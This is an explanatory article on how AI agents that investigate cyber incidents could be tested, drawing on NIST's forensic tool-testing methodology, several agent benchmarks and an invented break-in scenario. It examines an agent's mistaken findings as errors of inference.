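# Testing AI Agents That Investigate Cyber Incidents: Lessons from Forensic Tool Testing

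## What investigation agents do and why they are tested

An investigation agent is an AI system that examines digital evidence with tools, over many steps, and reports what happened. The evidence comes from computers and networks that someone may have broken into, and includes copies of hard drives and working memory, as well as telemetry, the records that computers and networks produce as they run. Human analysts have long done this work, which is called digital forensics. Some work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for signs of attack, and need an answer fast enough to stop an intruder. Others work for the police or the courts and need findings they can defend if disputed. Agents built on large language models now do part of the work in SOCs. Testing them matters because it is hard to tell from reading a fluent account of a break-in whether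 it is true.

### An invented incident

In this example, an accounts clerk at a small company works on a Windows computer named FIN-07. On Monday she types her password into a fake copy of the company's login page, which sends it to an attacker. At 02:14 on Tuesday the attacker uses her account to log in to FIN-07 from outside. At 02:21 the attacker installs a small program and adds a scheduled task (an entry in the operating system's list of jobs to run automatically) so that the program restarts whenever the computer does. Security analysts call this persistence. At 02:40 the program sends a copy of the payroll spreadsheet to an outside server, which analysts call exfiltration. The only automatic detection rule that matches any of this activity detects new scheduled tasks, and it raises an alert at 02:21.

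In the morning an analyst, or an agent, has to start from that alert and work out what else happened. Four kinds of evidence could help. A disk image is an exact copy of everything on a storage device, including space no longer in use. A memory capture is a copy of the computer's working memory, taken while the machine is running. The event log is the operating system's time-stamped record of events such as logins and program starts. A network capture records the traffic that passed over the network.

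| Step | Where a trace may lie | Why it may be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen password, Monday | Disk image: browser history with the address of the false page | The clerk cleared her history, or typed the password on her own phone |
| Login, 02:14 | Event log: account, time and origin. Network capture: the connection | Nobody had switched on the logging of logins, or newer entries have overwritten the old ones |
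| Program set to restart, 02:21 | Disk image: the scheduled task and the program file. Memory capture: the running program | The attacker deleted the file and other data took its place; someone switched the computer off |
| File copied out, 02:40 | Network capture: time, destination and size of the transfer. Disk image: when a program last opened the spreadsheet | Nobody was recording traffic, or encryption hid the contents; a later program opened the file and changed the time |

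NIST's *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, a 2006 handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes most of these traces and most of the ways to lose them. Deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until the operating system writes something else there, which is why a disk image covers unused space too. Memory is far more fragile because its contents disappear when somebody switches the computer off, and even unplugging the network cable can deprive the analyst of information. An administrator who reasonably responds at 08:00 by switching off the computer may therefore destroy the best record of the attacker's program. The volume of data also makes investigation difficult. In NIST's example, one day's firewall log holds millions of records, of which perhaps five matter.

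No single trace establishes what happened. The event log ties the 02:14 login to the clerk's account, but the clerk was asleep. The spreadsheet's access time and the size of the transfer fit a theft, but also fit a nightly backup to a cloud service. NIST asks analysts to try to prove or disprove each plausible explanation, and it accepts a decision that "no conclusion can yet be drawn" as a proper result. The investigation ends with a report of findings, each a factual claim such as "someone used the clerk's account to log in to FIN-07 at 02:14" or "a scheduled task restarts this program at every startup."

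### Triage, investigation and response

Hubbard's *The Augmented Analyst* divides the work of a SOC into collecting data, detecting threats, triaging alerts, investigating the ones that matter, and responding. People often treat triage, investigation, and response as one task when they talk about agents, but testing an agent on one of them gives little information about how well it does the others.

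Triage means deciding whether an alert is a real attack. The rule that fired on FIN-07 would also fire when the IT department installs a backup program, so most of its alerts will be harmless. Whoever does triage either closes the alert or escalates it to someone for a closer look. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review.

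An investigation establishes what happened and how far it went. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives language models one triage task and three investigation tasks: finding the attacker's persistence, movement to other machines, and exfiltration. Each investigation task needs a specific answer, such as the time of the change or the name of the file, while triage needs only a yes or a no.

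Response means deciding what to do about the incident, for example to reset the clerk's password, take FIN-07 off the network and delete the scheduled task. Mistakes in the investigation lead to mistakes in the response. If the attacker had added a second scheduled task and the report left it out, the team would clean the machine and put it back on the network with that task still in place, and the attacker would regain control of it.

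An agent can be good at triage and much weaker at investigation. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 794 simulated cases in cloud systems. Amazon Web Services built the agent and employs the researchers. The agent recognised 97.1% of the attacks, but on those same attack cases it reported only 41.9% of the findings that required searching beyond the alert. In the extreme case, which the researchers call "alert parroting", an agent restates the alert in other words and happens to be right.

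### Model, harness and tool call

The language model at the centre of an agent takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a disk image itself. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, limits and checks. The harness first gives the model the alert and a list of available tools. The model then produces a tool call, a structured request such as "list the scheduled tasks on FIN-07". The harness runs the tool, adds the output to the model's input and prompts it for the next step. This repeats until the model produces a report or reaches a limit. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) treats this loop of choosing a tool, observing the result and repeating as what separates an agent from a model that answers a single prompt.

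For example, the *SEC536* course page from SANS Institute, a security training organisation, describes how its chief of research, Rob T. Lee, connected Claude Code to the SIFT Workstation. Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, is the harness and runs one of Anthropic's Claude models. SIFT, a collection of forensic programs, supplies the tools.

The harness greatly affects the result. Tsegai and colleagues gave one model, GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025), the same search tools and the same 1,247 alerts, and varied how the harness organised the work and how many tool calls it allowed. Five common arrangements missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. A sixth, the team's own design, AIDA, missed 3.1%. In AIDA, one instance of the model must commit to a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides, requiring stronger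 evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. A reliability figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and tools, not to the model alone.

The same experiment suggests that missing traces can lead an agent to dismiss real attacks. In one of the five arrangements, the model chooses each search after seeing the result of the last. It dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. This is a correlation, and the alerts with fruitless searches may have been harder. Still, an empty result shows only that one search found nothing, and none of the five arrangements checked whether the agent had looked in enough places.

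### Missed attacks and false alarms

A triage verdict can be wrong in two ways. A missed attack is an attack that the agent reports as harmless or does not report (statisticians call it a false negative). A false alarm is harmless activity that the agent reports as an attack (a false positive). The published rates for AIDA work out to these counts:

| | Agent escalated the alert | Agent dismissed the alert | Total |
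| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of an attack | 218 caught | 7 missed attacks | 225 |
| Harmless | 12 false alarms | 1,010 rightly dismissed | 1,022 |

All four cells are necessary because an agent that dismissed every alert would be right 82% of the time on this collection but catch no attacks. The table also warrants some caution because Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA after studying failures on these same alerts. In addition, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a website for weaknesses, which is very different from the scheduled task on FIN-07.

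Analysts spend roughly 75 minutes investigating the average alert, according to *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a survey by Prophet Security, which sells such agents. At that rate, the 12 false alarms in the table would take an analyst about 15 hours. Some systems produce many more. On one of Anand and colleagues' two sets of logs, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (both 2025 models) each caught all five attacks in the triage task, but GPT-5 flagged 12 of the 145 harmless stretches of log as malicious, while Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 116. A team using Gemini 2.5 Pro would soon stop reading its alerts and so miss real attacks. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on alert triage, cites the breach of the American retailer Target as a case where warnings were lost among too many other alerts.

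A missed attack leaves the attacker inside the network, where they can take more data or move to other machines. *CORTEX* quotes IBM's 2025 figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Begimher and colleagues consider missing an attack so much worse than wasting analysts' time that their combined score weights detecting attacks nine times as heavily as rejecting false alarms. That weighting is a judgment, and a team with two analysts and a thousand alerts a day might choose a different one.

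The four cells count verdicts on alerts, but a report on a real attack can also be wrong in its details. Suppose the report on FIN-07 reads "the clerk copied the payroll file at 02:40". The time, the file and the account are correct, but the clerk is a victim whose account the attacker used. Inside the company, this mistake might lead to some lost hours and an apology. But NIST lists helping to prosecute a specific person among the uses of forensic results, and in a trial or a disciplinary hearing the clerk could lose her job or her liberty because of the same sentence. The mistake could also damage a sound case against somebody else, since a defence lawyer who exposes one false finding has a reason to question all the others. For evidence that may be used in such proceedings, NIST advises logging every step and every tool so that another analyst can repeat the process.

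### Who uses these agents

Most security teams use some form of AI, and a minority use agents. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, found that 79% of 444 SOC practitioners use AI or machine-learning tools of any kind, while 36% have made them part of a defined workflow. The figures for agents come from vendors, and they differ. Palmer (2026), in *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, reports a survey by the threat-intelligence company Flashpoint in which 25% of security teams were actively using agents, 20% were running closed pilots, 35% were considering adoption within two years and 20% had no plans to adopt them. A month later, Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reported that 39% were using AI for autonomous investigations, from a survey by Dropzone AI, which makes agents for that purpose. The share using agents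 in late 2026 seems to be somewhere between a quarter and two-fifths.

Flashpoint's respondents mostly described modest jobs for agents, such as retrieving information and prioritizing alerts, along with some direct action such as blocking network addresses. Many were wary of giving an agent more authority than that, and one of them said that "an agent that's confidently wrong is worse than one that's slow". The people who rely on a forensic report also often didn't produce it. Crowley lists digital forensics among the work that SOCs most commonly outsource, so a client may receive findings without having seen the agent, the harness or the evidence.

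The case for using agents anyway is strong, because the alternative is often no investigation. In Dropzone's survey, 55% of alerts were never investigated. Lee once demonstrated an agent on stage that worked through a compromised computer in 14 minutes. According to SANS Institute, nobody in the audience doubted its speed, and their reaction was about trust. An analyst who repeats the whole investigation to check the agent's report loses most of the time the agent saved.

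People already rely on agents' verdicts without fully checking them. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) compared analysts who sorted suspicious emails with and without an agent's verdicts. Those with the agent stayed just as careful about emails it had judged malicious, but were less diligent about those it had judged harmless. The paper concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails judged harmless. Leaving them out may be right if the agent's error rate on such emails is known to be low, but it would be dangerous if nobody has measured that rate. Palmieri and colleagues, who reviewed 74 studies in this and neighbouring fields, concluded that demonstrations had advanced much faster than the methods for evaluating them. Ordinary forensic software has faced the same demand for evidence since 2000, when NIST began its Computer Forensics Tool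 Testing programme (CFTT). It is still an open question what would entitle someone to act on an agent's report without redoing the work.

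## How forensic tools are tested against a specification

When NIST started CFTT in 2000, nobody had written down what a forensic tool should do. NIST's *General Test Methodology for Computer Forensic Tools* (2001) lists this as one reason testing was difficult, along with the need for the tools to withstand scrutiny in court. NIST therefore had to write requirements first, which it did with the police agencies that used the tools. It then tested each tool against those requirements.

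Conformance testing checks a tool against a specification. In the international definition that NIST adopted, conformance is the "fulfillment by a product, process or service of specified requirements". A conformance test gives a result for each listed requirement. It doesn't test needs that nobody listed or show whether the tool is good in general.

### The seven steps

The 2001 method has seven steps, and NIST undertook to publish the results of each one for review.

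1. Expert users sort forensic functions into categories, such as copying a disk or searching for text, so that specialists can work on one category at a time.
2. Experts from federal, state and local police forces draft the requirements for a category, and the people who use such tools review the draft until there is a consensus.
3. NIST turns each requirement into test assertions.
4. NIST writes test code, the software that measures whether an assertion held.
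5. NIST chooses test cases. There is never enough money for all the possible ones, so expert opinion, public comment and statistical advice narrow them down.
6. NIST fixes the procedure, including how to prepare the equipment, what to check before starting and which records to keep.
7. NIST reports the results.

The first step is needed because forensic programs differ so much in what they offer. *Computer Forensic Tool Testing at NIST* (Lyle, 2006) compares them to Swiss army knives. One has a corkscrew and another has scissors, so a single test for "knives" would fit neither. NIST tests each function separately, so a product that copies and searches disks gets one test for copying and another for searching. The programme still works this way, according to NIST's *Methodology Overview* (2017, last updated May 2026).

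A specification is the written list of requirements for one function. A test assertion is a single statement, derived from a requirement, that a tester can check as true or false after a test. A test case is one run of the tool under stated conditions with a stated expected result. A test case can check several assertions, and an assertion can apply to several cases. In NIST's plan for disk-copying tools, the assertion that the copy is accurate applies to 13 of the 26 test cases, and the case that uses a faulty disk checks 13 assertions. NIST publishes tables that link requirements to assertions and assertions to cases, so readers can see how much testing each requirement gets.

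The test code needs testing too. Lyle asks that it measure the right thing correctly and that NIST validate it again after every change. He warns that this can be a lot of work and that the test code may need more detailed requirements than the forensic tool does.

### Disk imaging, from requirement to verdict

Disk imaging means copying a disk so that an analyst can examine the copy instead of the original. The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Department of Justice, helps fund CFTT and publishes many of its reports. The institute's web page *The Computer Forensic Tool Testing Project* lists the four top-level requirements of the first imaging specification: the tool must duplicate the disk, leave the original unaltered, log read errors and come with correct documentation.

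Even the first of these was hard to test as written. In Lyle's example, the draft requirement was "All digital data is acquired". A drive stores data in small blocks called sectors, and some drives have settings that hide some of their sectors by making the drive appear smaller than it is. It was unclear whether "all" included these hidden sectors. A tool could also copy every sector but get some of the contents wrong. NIST replaced the draft with three requirements, covering the visible sectors, the hidden sectors and the accuracy of whatever the tool copies.

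NIST's *Digital Data Acquisition Tool Specification* (2004) defines "complete" and "accurate". A copy is complete if every bit on the source has a corresponding bit in the copy. It is accurate if every bit the tool could read has the same value in both places and a "benign fill" replaces any bits it could not read. A benign fill is something nobody could mistake for evidence, such as a row of zeros or text explaining that the data did not come from the disk. The tool must also tell the user the type and location of any read error it could not resolve.

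The next document, NIST's *Digital Data Acquisition Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* (2005), turns these requirements into assertions and explains how to measure each one. Several measurements use a hash, a short value that a program computes from data. In practice, changing even one bit of the data changes the hash. The National Institute of Justice's *Test Results for Digital Data Acquisition Tool* (2008) applies the plan to DCCIdd 2.0, an imaging program from the US Department of Defense. The table lists six of the assertions with their results and gives only the main clause of the longer assertions.

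| Assertion | How the tester checks it | Result for DCCIdd 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "All visible sectors are acquired from the digital source" | Compare the number of sectors copied with the known number | No anomaly in 37 tests |
| "All hidden sectors are acquired from the digital source" | The same, on a drive with a known number of hidden sectors | 3 tests; the tool missed one kind of hidden area |
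| "All sectors acquired from the digital source are acquired accurately" | Compare hashes; if they differ, compare the data directly | 37 tests; zeros replaced some readable sectors |
| After a read error, "the tool notifies the user of the error type and location" | Use a drive that fails at known places | No anomaly in 1 test |
| After a read error, "the tool uses a benign fill" | Compare the copy with the original at those places | No anomaly in 1 test |
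| "the digital source is unchanged by the acquisition process" | Compute a hash of the original before and after | No anomaly in 38 tests |

The accuracy failure came from a single test case, which needs a drive that fails in the same places every time. Lyle lists reliably faulty hardware among the programme's challenges. *Issues with imaging drives containing faulty sectors* (2007) describes three such drives, made by manipulating the area where a drive stores its own system data. One had 54 faulty sectors, the same number as the drive in the DCCIdd test.

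DCCIdd correctly wrote zeros in place of the sectors that it could not read, but it also wrote zeros in place of healthy ones nearby. In the setup that NIST tested, the program behaved as if the drive were divided into runs of eight sectors, each starting at an address that is a multiple of eight, and it wrote zeros for the whole run if one sector was faulty. In NIST's example, sector 18,652,594 was faulty, and the program wrote zeros for sectors 18,652,592 to 18,652,599. Each such run can lose up to seven readable sectors, or about 3,500 bytes at the usual sector size. An analyst who later finds zeros there cannot tell from the image alone whether the original was blank. The other 36 accuracy tests would not have revealed this fault, because DCCIdd copies a healthy drive perfectly.

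### What a report must state

The report on DCCIdd gives no overall mark. According to *Ten years of computer forensic tool testing* (Lyle, Guttman and Ayers, 2011), CFTT's results are meant to help toolmakers improve their products and help users choose a tool. A single grade would not serve either purpose very well. A police laboratory that often handles damaged drives would care a lot about the lost sectors, while another might rarely encounter the problem.

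The 2001 methodology requires a report to identify the product and its version and patches, name the vendor and the person who authorised the report, describe where the tests ran and with which test software, and give the criteria for each measurement. The later test plans give an expected result for each test case, and the reports list the actual result beside it. According to NIST's *CFTT Raw Test Files*, NIST also posts the log files from its tests so that outsiders can examine the data behind a report.

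These details affect how far a reader can rely on the findings. The plan for imaging tools has 34 assertions, and the DCCIdd report lists 11 of them as untested, mostly because the program lacked the relevant feature. In a few cases, NIST had no device to generate the necessary errors. The table above also shows that the evidence on read-error messages comes from one test. Someone who heard only that DCCIdd "passed on read errors" would not know about the untested assertions or the reliance on a single test.

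The environment a tool runs in matters just as much. NIST ran DCCIdd on Helix, a version of Linux that starts from a CD. DCCIdd cannot undo either of the two ways a drive can hide sectors, but it copied one kind of hidden area in full because Helix had already removed the setting that hid it. The Office of Justice Programs' *Test Results for Digital Data Acquisition Tool* (2012) covers a different imaging program, SMART. The Linux CD from which SMART ran altered 88 sectors on a source drive, which an imaging tool must not do. In both reports, the results depend on the program and the operating system under it, much as an agent's results depend on the model and its harness.

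This is also why NIST requires results to be both repeatable and reproducible. Repeatability means getting the same result again with the same computer, disk and mode of operation. Reproducibility means getting it with another computer, disk and operator. Without repeatability, one test is a poor guide to the next, and nobody can work out whether two laboratories disagree because of their equipment or by chance. But a repeatable result can still depend on something peculiar to one laboratory. DCCIdd would copy that hidden area every time under Helix, whereas a laboratory that started it from a system that leaves the setting alone would always get an incomplete copy. NIST similarly warns that a USB connection or another version of Linux might change the length of the runs of lost sectors.

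When a result looks wrong, Lyle first looks for a hardware or procedural problem in the test itself. NIST then runs more cases and discusses the findings with the vendor and other laboratories. He reports that by 2006 several vendors had changed their products or documentation, and that some high-profile court cases had cited CFTT.

### String search, precision and recall

An imaging test compares a copy with the original, but a search test needs a disk on which the tester already knows where every match is. NIST's *Forensic String Searching Tool Test Assertions and Test Plan* (2018) describes how to build one. The tester fills a drive with zeros, divides it into partitions, and puts each search term into at least one ordinary file and one deleted file in every partition. Ten test cases cover different kinds of search. The simplest is a search for a single word such as "DireWolf". Others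 are searches for Arabic or Korean text, telephone numbers in several formats, or a word split across two fragments of a file, which a tool will miss if it reads the disk in physical order. One case checks that a search for all forms of "plan" finds "planning" but not "planet".

NIST calls the correct answers the match set and the tool's answers the response set. A tool passes or fails each of two assertions. The first is "All elements of the response set are members of the match set", meaning that everything the tool reports is correct. The second is "All members of the match set are included in the response set", meaning that the tool misses nothing.

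Two common measures show how nearly a tool meets these assertions. Precision is the share of the tool's answers that are correct, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false positives. Recall is the share of the correct answers that the tool found, or true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Suppose three lines on a disk contain "DireWolf", and a tool returns four lines, two of which are correct. Its precision is 2/4, or 0.5, and its recall is 2/3, or about 0.67.

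The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.57. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A tool that returned all 1,000 lines of a file to catch those three would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.003. The ordinary average would be about 0.5, but the F1 score would be 0.006.

F1 makes tools easy to rank, but it leaves out some of what CFTT checks. The tool that scored 0.57 violated both assertions, but the score alone doesn't show whether it reported false matches or missed real ones. NIST's plan has three more assertions that precision and recall don't cover. They require the tool to name the file that contains each match, give the match's location accurately and display its characters properly.

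### Language models on NIST's search tests in 2025

String search was the first CFTT suite that researchers applied to language models. *AutoDFBench* (Wickramasekara, Densmore and colleagues, 2025) had five models write search scripts for NIST's Windows and Linux images. Software then ran the scripts and compared their output with NIST's expected results. Each model attempted 121 cases in two scripting languages, with two prompts and ten repetitions of each combination, for a total of 24,200 tests across the five models.

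The models did badly. None averaged an F1 above 0.043, even with a 418-word prompt that suggested libraries and commands. Two of them, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had solved at least 90% of the tasks in HumanEval, a general programming test. The repetitions were the most useful part of the design. When Wickramasekara and colleagues took the best of the ten runs for every case, the highest score rose to about 0.43, ten times the highest average. An ordinary search program gives the same output each time, so it doesn't matter which run a score came from. For a language model, the report has to include this information, because a developer who published only the best runs would badly mislead anyone planning to run the model once.

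A month later, Cherif, Bisztray and colleagues (2025), in *DFIR-Metric*, compared what models know about forensics with what they can do. Fourteen models answered 700 multiple-choice questions drawn largely from professional certifications and official documents, and the best got about 93% right. Nine of the fourteen then wrote scripts for about 500 search tasks based on NIST's data. The most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved five of them. Many scripts did not run at all, which would make an agent of little use in practice. Others found the right text but failed because they broke the strict output format, where one misplaced bracket was enough to fail the task.

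Since nearly every model scored close to zero, Cherif and colleagues added a partial-credit measure with four criteria, such as whether the script looked in the right part of the disk. GPT-4.1 came first on this measure with 38.5%, although it solved only one task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved five and got 24.8%. The order of the two models therefore depends on the measure, and it's hard to say which model an investigator should prefer.

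The two studies provide little evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the models are old and had to deliver a finished script without running and correcting it. A harness mainly lets a model do both. Still, the gap between 93% on questions and about 1% on tasks is a good reason to test a function by having the system perform it.

### AutoDFBench 1.0

*AutoDFBench 1.0* (Wickramasekara, Mihiranga and colleagues, 2026) covers much more of CFTT than the earlier version, turning five of NIST's suites into 63 test cases with 10,968 scenarios. The software accepts output from a conventional tool, an agent or a script written by a model, compares it with a stored answer key, and returns precision, recall and F1.

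| Suite | What the tool has to do | Cases | Scenarios | Cases not run in the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String search | Find every match for a given text | 10 | 1,844 | 0 |
| Deleted-file recovery | Restore deleted files with the help of the records that the file system still has | 14 | 8,147 | 6 |
| File carving | Rebuild files from their contents alone when those records are gone | 7 | 108 | 1 |
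| Windows registry recovery | Read the database of Windows settings, including damaged and manipulated copies | 28 | 49 | 3 |
| SQLite recovery | Recover data, including deleted rows, from a type of small database common in browsers and phone apps | 4 | 820 | 0 |

The overall AutoDFBench Score is the average of the five suite scores, so the 49 registry scenarios together count as much as the 8,147 scenarios for deleted files.

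The published results are almost all perfect F1 scores of 1, but the paper doesn't score any AI model. For most suites, Wickramasekara and colleagues submitted data taken from NIST's own files and documentation to see whether the scoring software would mark correct answers as correct, and it did. They also ran The Sleuth Kit, a free set of forensic programs, on some of the simplest deleted-file cases, and it too scored 1. This is a sensible check on test code, but it would not catch a scorer that was too lenient.

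The scorer is stricter in some suites than in others. In the main deleted-file cases, a file counts as recovered only if the tool found every block of it. In file carving, a picture counts if it opens and at least 20% of its bytes match the original. Wickramasekara and colleagues chose 20% because every picture they judged usable in a trial run exceeded it. This threshold may be reasonable for an investigator who only needs to recognise a photograph, but it makes an F1 of 1 a much weaker result for carving than for deleted files.

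Only the registry suite produced varied scores in the trial. NIST supplies registry files without a list of their contents, so the researchers extracted the contents with regipy, a free software library, and used its output as the answer key. Regipy therefore scored 1. A second library, python-registry, scored about 0.95 on most cases, but its scores ranged from 0.0036 to 0.999. The researchers treat both sets of scores as confirmation that the answer key is valid, which seems too generous. The two libraries disagree, and the comparison does not show which is right, so a tool that read a difficult file more accurately than regipy would lose marks where their outputs differed.

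Ten of the 63 cases were not run, mostly because data on the correct answers was missing. Six of the ten involve deleted files, including the cases where other data has partly or wholly overwritten a file and one with chaotic file-system activity. These are probably the closest to real incidents, since an attacker like the one on FIN-07 may well delete the program afterwards.

### Using the tools

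All of these suites test single functions. Suppose an agent on the FIN-07 case has tools with perfect scores. One finds the payroll file's name wherever it occurs, another restores the attacker's deleted program, and a third reads the clerk's browser history, including the rows she cleared. The agent could still wrongly infer from the use of the clerk's account that she committed the theft. None of the 10,968 scenarios tests that kind of inference, whether an agent picks the right search, or what it concludes when a search finds nothing. Wickramasekara and colleagues acknowledge that their software does not yet evaluate the meaning or context of a result.

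CFTT's 2004 imaging specification deliberately leaves the proper or improper use of a tool out of its scope. That made sense when the user was a trained analyst who could explain in court why she ran a search and how she interpreted the result. An investigation agent is itself the user of the tools, so most of what it does falls outside that scope. To test that work by NIST's method, someone would first have to write requirements for it.

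## Turning an investigation into statements that can be checked

There is a serious objection to writing requirements for an investigation. People can agree in advance on what makes a good copy of a disk, but nobody knows in advance what an investigation will find or which steps it will take. The argument goes like this:

1. A specification needs functions that people have agreed on.
2. An investigation has no fixed course, because each step depends on what the previous one found.
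3. Therefore nobody can write a specification for an investigation.

Security Today (2026) raises a similar difficulty in an article about a benchmark that had models search for malicious events. A defender works from noisy, partial evidence without knowing how many malicious events there are, whereas an attacker has a clear "win state", such as gaining full control of a computer. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected only about 2% of the events and often stopped early because they judged the task complete.

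### The course can stay free

A specification needs agreed functions, but people can agree on them while drafting it. Forensic tools had no agreed functions until NIST drafted requirements with the tools' users. NIST's 2001 methodology also follows an international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, which allows for cases where no standard test method exists. A laboratory that develops its own method must show that the method suits its intended use, and NIST also requires experts and other interested parties to review it.

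Drafting these statements for investigation agents could start from existing guidance. Under NIST's 2006 handbook, human analysts should log their steps and test each plausible explanation. In 2026 SANS Institute made similar duties a condition of entry to Find Evil!, a competition for investigation agents that drew 291 submissions. Every agent had to trace each finding to a specific piece of evidence, correct its own errors without human help, and write a structured narrative instead of a raw log. Although one organiser's rules are not a consensus, they suggest that practitioners can name duties that apply to any case.

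An investigation has no fixed course. One analyst might start the FIN-07 case with the event log and another with the memory capture, and neither would be wrong. But a specification doesn't have to prescribe the course, and NIST's specifications don't. The requirements for search tools cover what the tool returns and leave the method of searching to the toolmaker. A specification for investigations could likewise let the agent choose its steps. It would state the duties that apply whatever the agent does, such as leaving the evidence unaltered, and the results that a correct report must contain.

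Even so, nobody can check that a report on a real case covers everything the attacker did, because nobody has the full list. In a test, the builders carried out the attack and can compare the report with their answer key, though this check is only as complete as the key. The nearest substitute in a real case is to require the agent to say where it looked and where it didn't.

### Eight assertions for FIN-07

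NIST wants a test assertion to be independent and complete as well as testable. "The report is accurate" would not qualify because it combines several things that could fail separately, as the first draft of NIST's imaging requirement did.

The eight assertions below, like the incident, are made up for illustration and don't come from a published standard. A "judge" is a person, or a language model given written criteria, that reads the report and decides whether an assertion holds.

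| Subject | Assertion | Example from FIN-07 | Who can check it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence unchanged | Every evidence file has the same hash after the investigation as before | Compare the hashes of the disk image, memory capture, event log and network capture | Program |
| Tool output read correctly | Every value that a finding takes from a tool's output matches that output | The login record shows 02:14, so a finding that gives 02:41 fails | Program |
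| Finding traceable | Every finding cites a record that exists in the evidence | The finding about persistence cites the scheduled task's entry on the disk image | Program |
| Finding supported | The cited records justify the finding | The login record justifies "someone used the clerk's account" but not "the clerk logged in" | Judge |
| Order of events | The report puts events in the order in which they happened | Login, then scheduled task, then transfer | Program, with an answer key |
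| Scope | The report lists every affected computer, account and file, and no others | FIN-07, the clerk's account and the payroll spreadsheet | Program, with an answer key |
| Alternatives considered | For each finding about who acted or why, the report gives the most plausible rival explanation and the evidence for and against it | The transfer at 02:40 might have been a nightly backup | Judge |
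| Doubt stated | The report marks as open any question that the evidence cannot settle | If the testers withhold the network capture, the report no longer states as fact that the spreadsheet left the company | Judge, or a program if the answer key lists the open questions |

A company could check the hashes, values and citations in every real investigation, because those checks require no knowledge of the attack. The checks on order and scope require an answer key, so they only work in a test. The scope assertion also combines two statements, that the report misses nothing and that it adds nothing. A real specification would separate them, as NIST did for string search.

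Most of the program checks also require the agent to report its findings in a fixed format, with separate fields for the time, the account and the file. A correct answer could then fail only because of its formatting, as in Cherif and colleagues' search tasks, so a test should count formatting failures separately from wrong findings.

Whether a record supports a finding depends on what the record means. For example, a login record identifies an account but not the person who used it. A program that compares values cannot make that distinction, so a judge has to make it.

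### Mulder's citation check

Mulder, the open-source agent that won Find Evil!, enforces traceability in software. Its harness records every tool call, with an identifier, in a log whose existing entries cannot be changed. According to the project's page (Evans, *mulder*), each finding must cite the identifiers of real tool calls. When the model submits a finding, the harness looks up each identifier and rejects the finding if any cited call never happened. According to the description of *mulder*'s November 2026 release, findings with fabricated citations are "structurally impossible to submit".

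This safeguard is worthwhile because a language model can invent a reference that looks real. But the check only shows that the agent ran the tool. The published description has no step that compares the tool's output with the finding.

In an example run in April 2026, Evans used Mulder with one of Anthropic's Sonnet models to investigate NIST's *Data Leakage Case* (2018). This practice case is about a fictional employee, Iaman Informant, who steals his company's secret project files for a rival. NIST acted out the theft on a virtual Windows computer and published a timeline of what the employee did. The agent produced 14 findings in 34 minutes and rated nine of them critical. At least three of those nine conflict with NIST's account, even though they cite real tool calls and are labeled "confirmed".

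The first concerns Google Drive. Windows keeps a small file for each program that runs, and the agent found that Windows had created one for Google Drive shortly after the employee erased his traces. The agent reported that theft through the cloud might be continuing, either because the program was still uploading files automatically or because the employee had started a final upload by hand. According to NIST, he had opened the program to sign out of his account. The agent's time and NIST's agree to within a minute once both are in the same time zone, so the agent had read the record correctly. But it was wrong to infer theft from the fact that the program had run, and both of its explanations assumed theft.

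In another finding, the agent reported that the employee had taken confidential documents from NASA, the National Institutes of Health and other US government bodies. Its tools had found those organisations' email and web addresses on the storage devices. But the agencies had lost nothing, because NIST had made the "secret" files from documents chosen at random from a public collection called Govdocs1. *NapierOne*, a paper on a newer collection of this kind, describes Govdocs1 as nearly one million files gathered by random searches of the US .gov domain. Digital Corpora's *Govdocs1* page lists them as freely redistributable. The way the test was built partly explains the error, and a human analyst might have made it too. Still, the agent did not follow up a clue in its own finding, which lists 63 occurrences of digitalcorpora.org, the site that distributes the collection.

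The remaining error is the date of the first theft by USB stick. The agent put it at 15 February 2015, but according to NIST, the employee first connected that stick on 23 March. The agent should have doubted its date, because its own timeline shows that the employee's user folder on the computer was created on 22 March. A program with an answer key would catch this mistake.

Another tool, *witness cli*, makes a stricter check. Each claim must name a record, a field in that record and the field's value. Before saving the claim, the software rereads the record and compares the values. This would catch a misquoted time, but the Google Drive finding would pass if the agent attached it to the program's name and the correct time, because the comparison doesn't test whether those values show a theft.

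Each Mulder investigation does include a phase for dealing with wrong inferences, in which the agent challenges the main account, tests rival hypotheses and looks for unused evidence. Before the investigation can proceed, the harness checks, among other things, that the agent ran the required audit tools. This check shows that the agent ran a review, but a judge has to decide whether the review was any good. In the April run, the agent had already searched for a second, unrelated incident and found no sign of one, but this did not correct the three findings. A single run is weak evidence about Mulder's reliability today, and Evans has since scored later runs against NIST's answer key. But the April run is enough to show that a finding can pass the citation check and still be wrong.

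SANS Institute advises buyers to ask whether an agent can prove a finding "or just cite one confidently". It answers that the winning agents cannot record a finding that doesn't lead to a real file, line or hash. That isn't proof, because an agent could confidently cite a real file that doesn't support the finding. The competition's judges went further and traced finalists' findings back to the raw evidence, which a citation check doesn't do.

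### SecRespond

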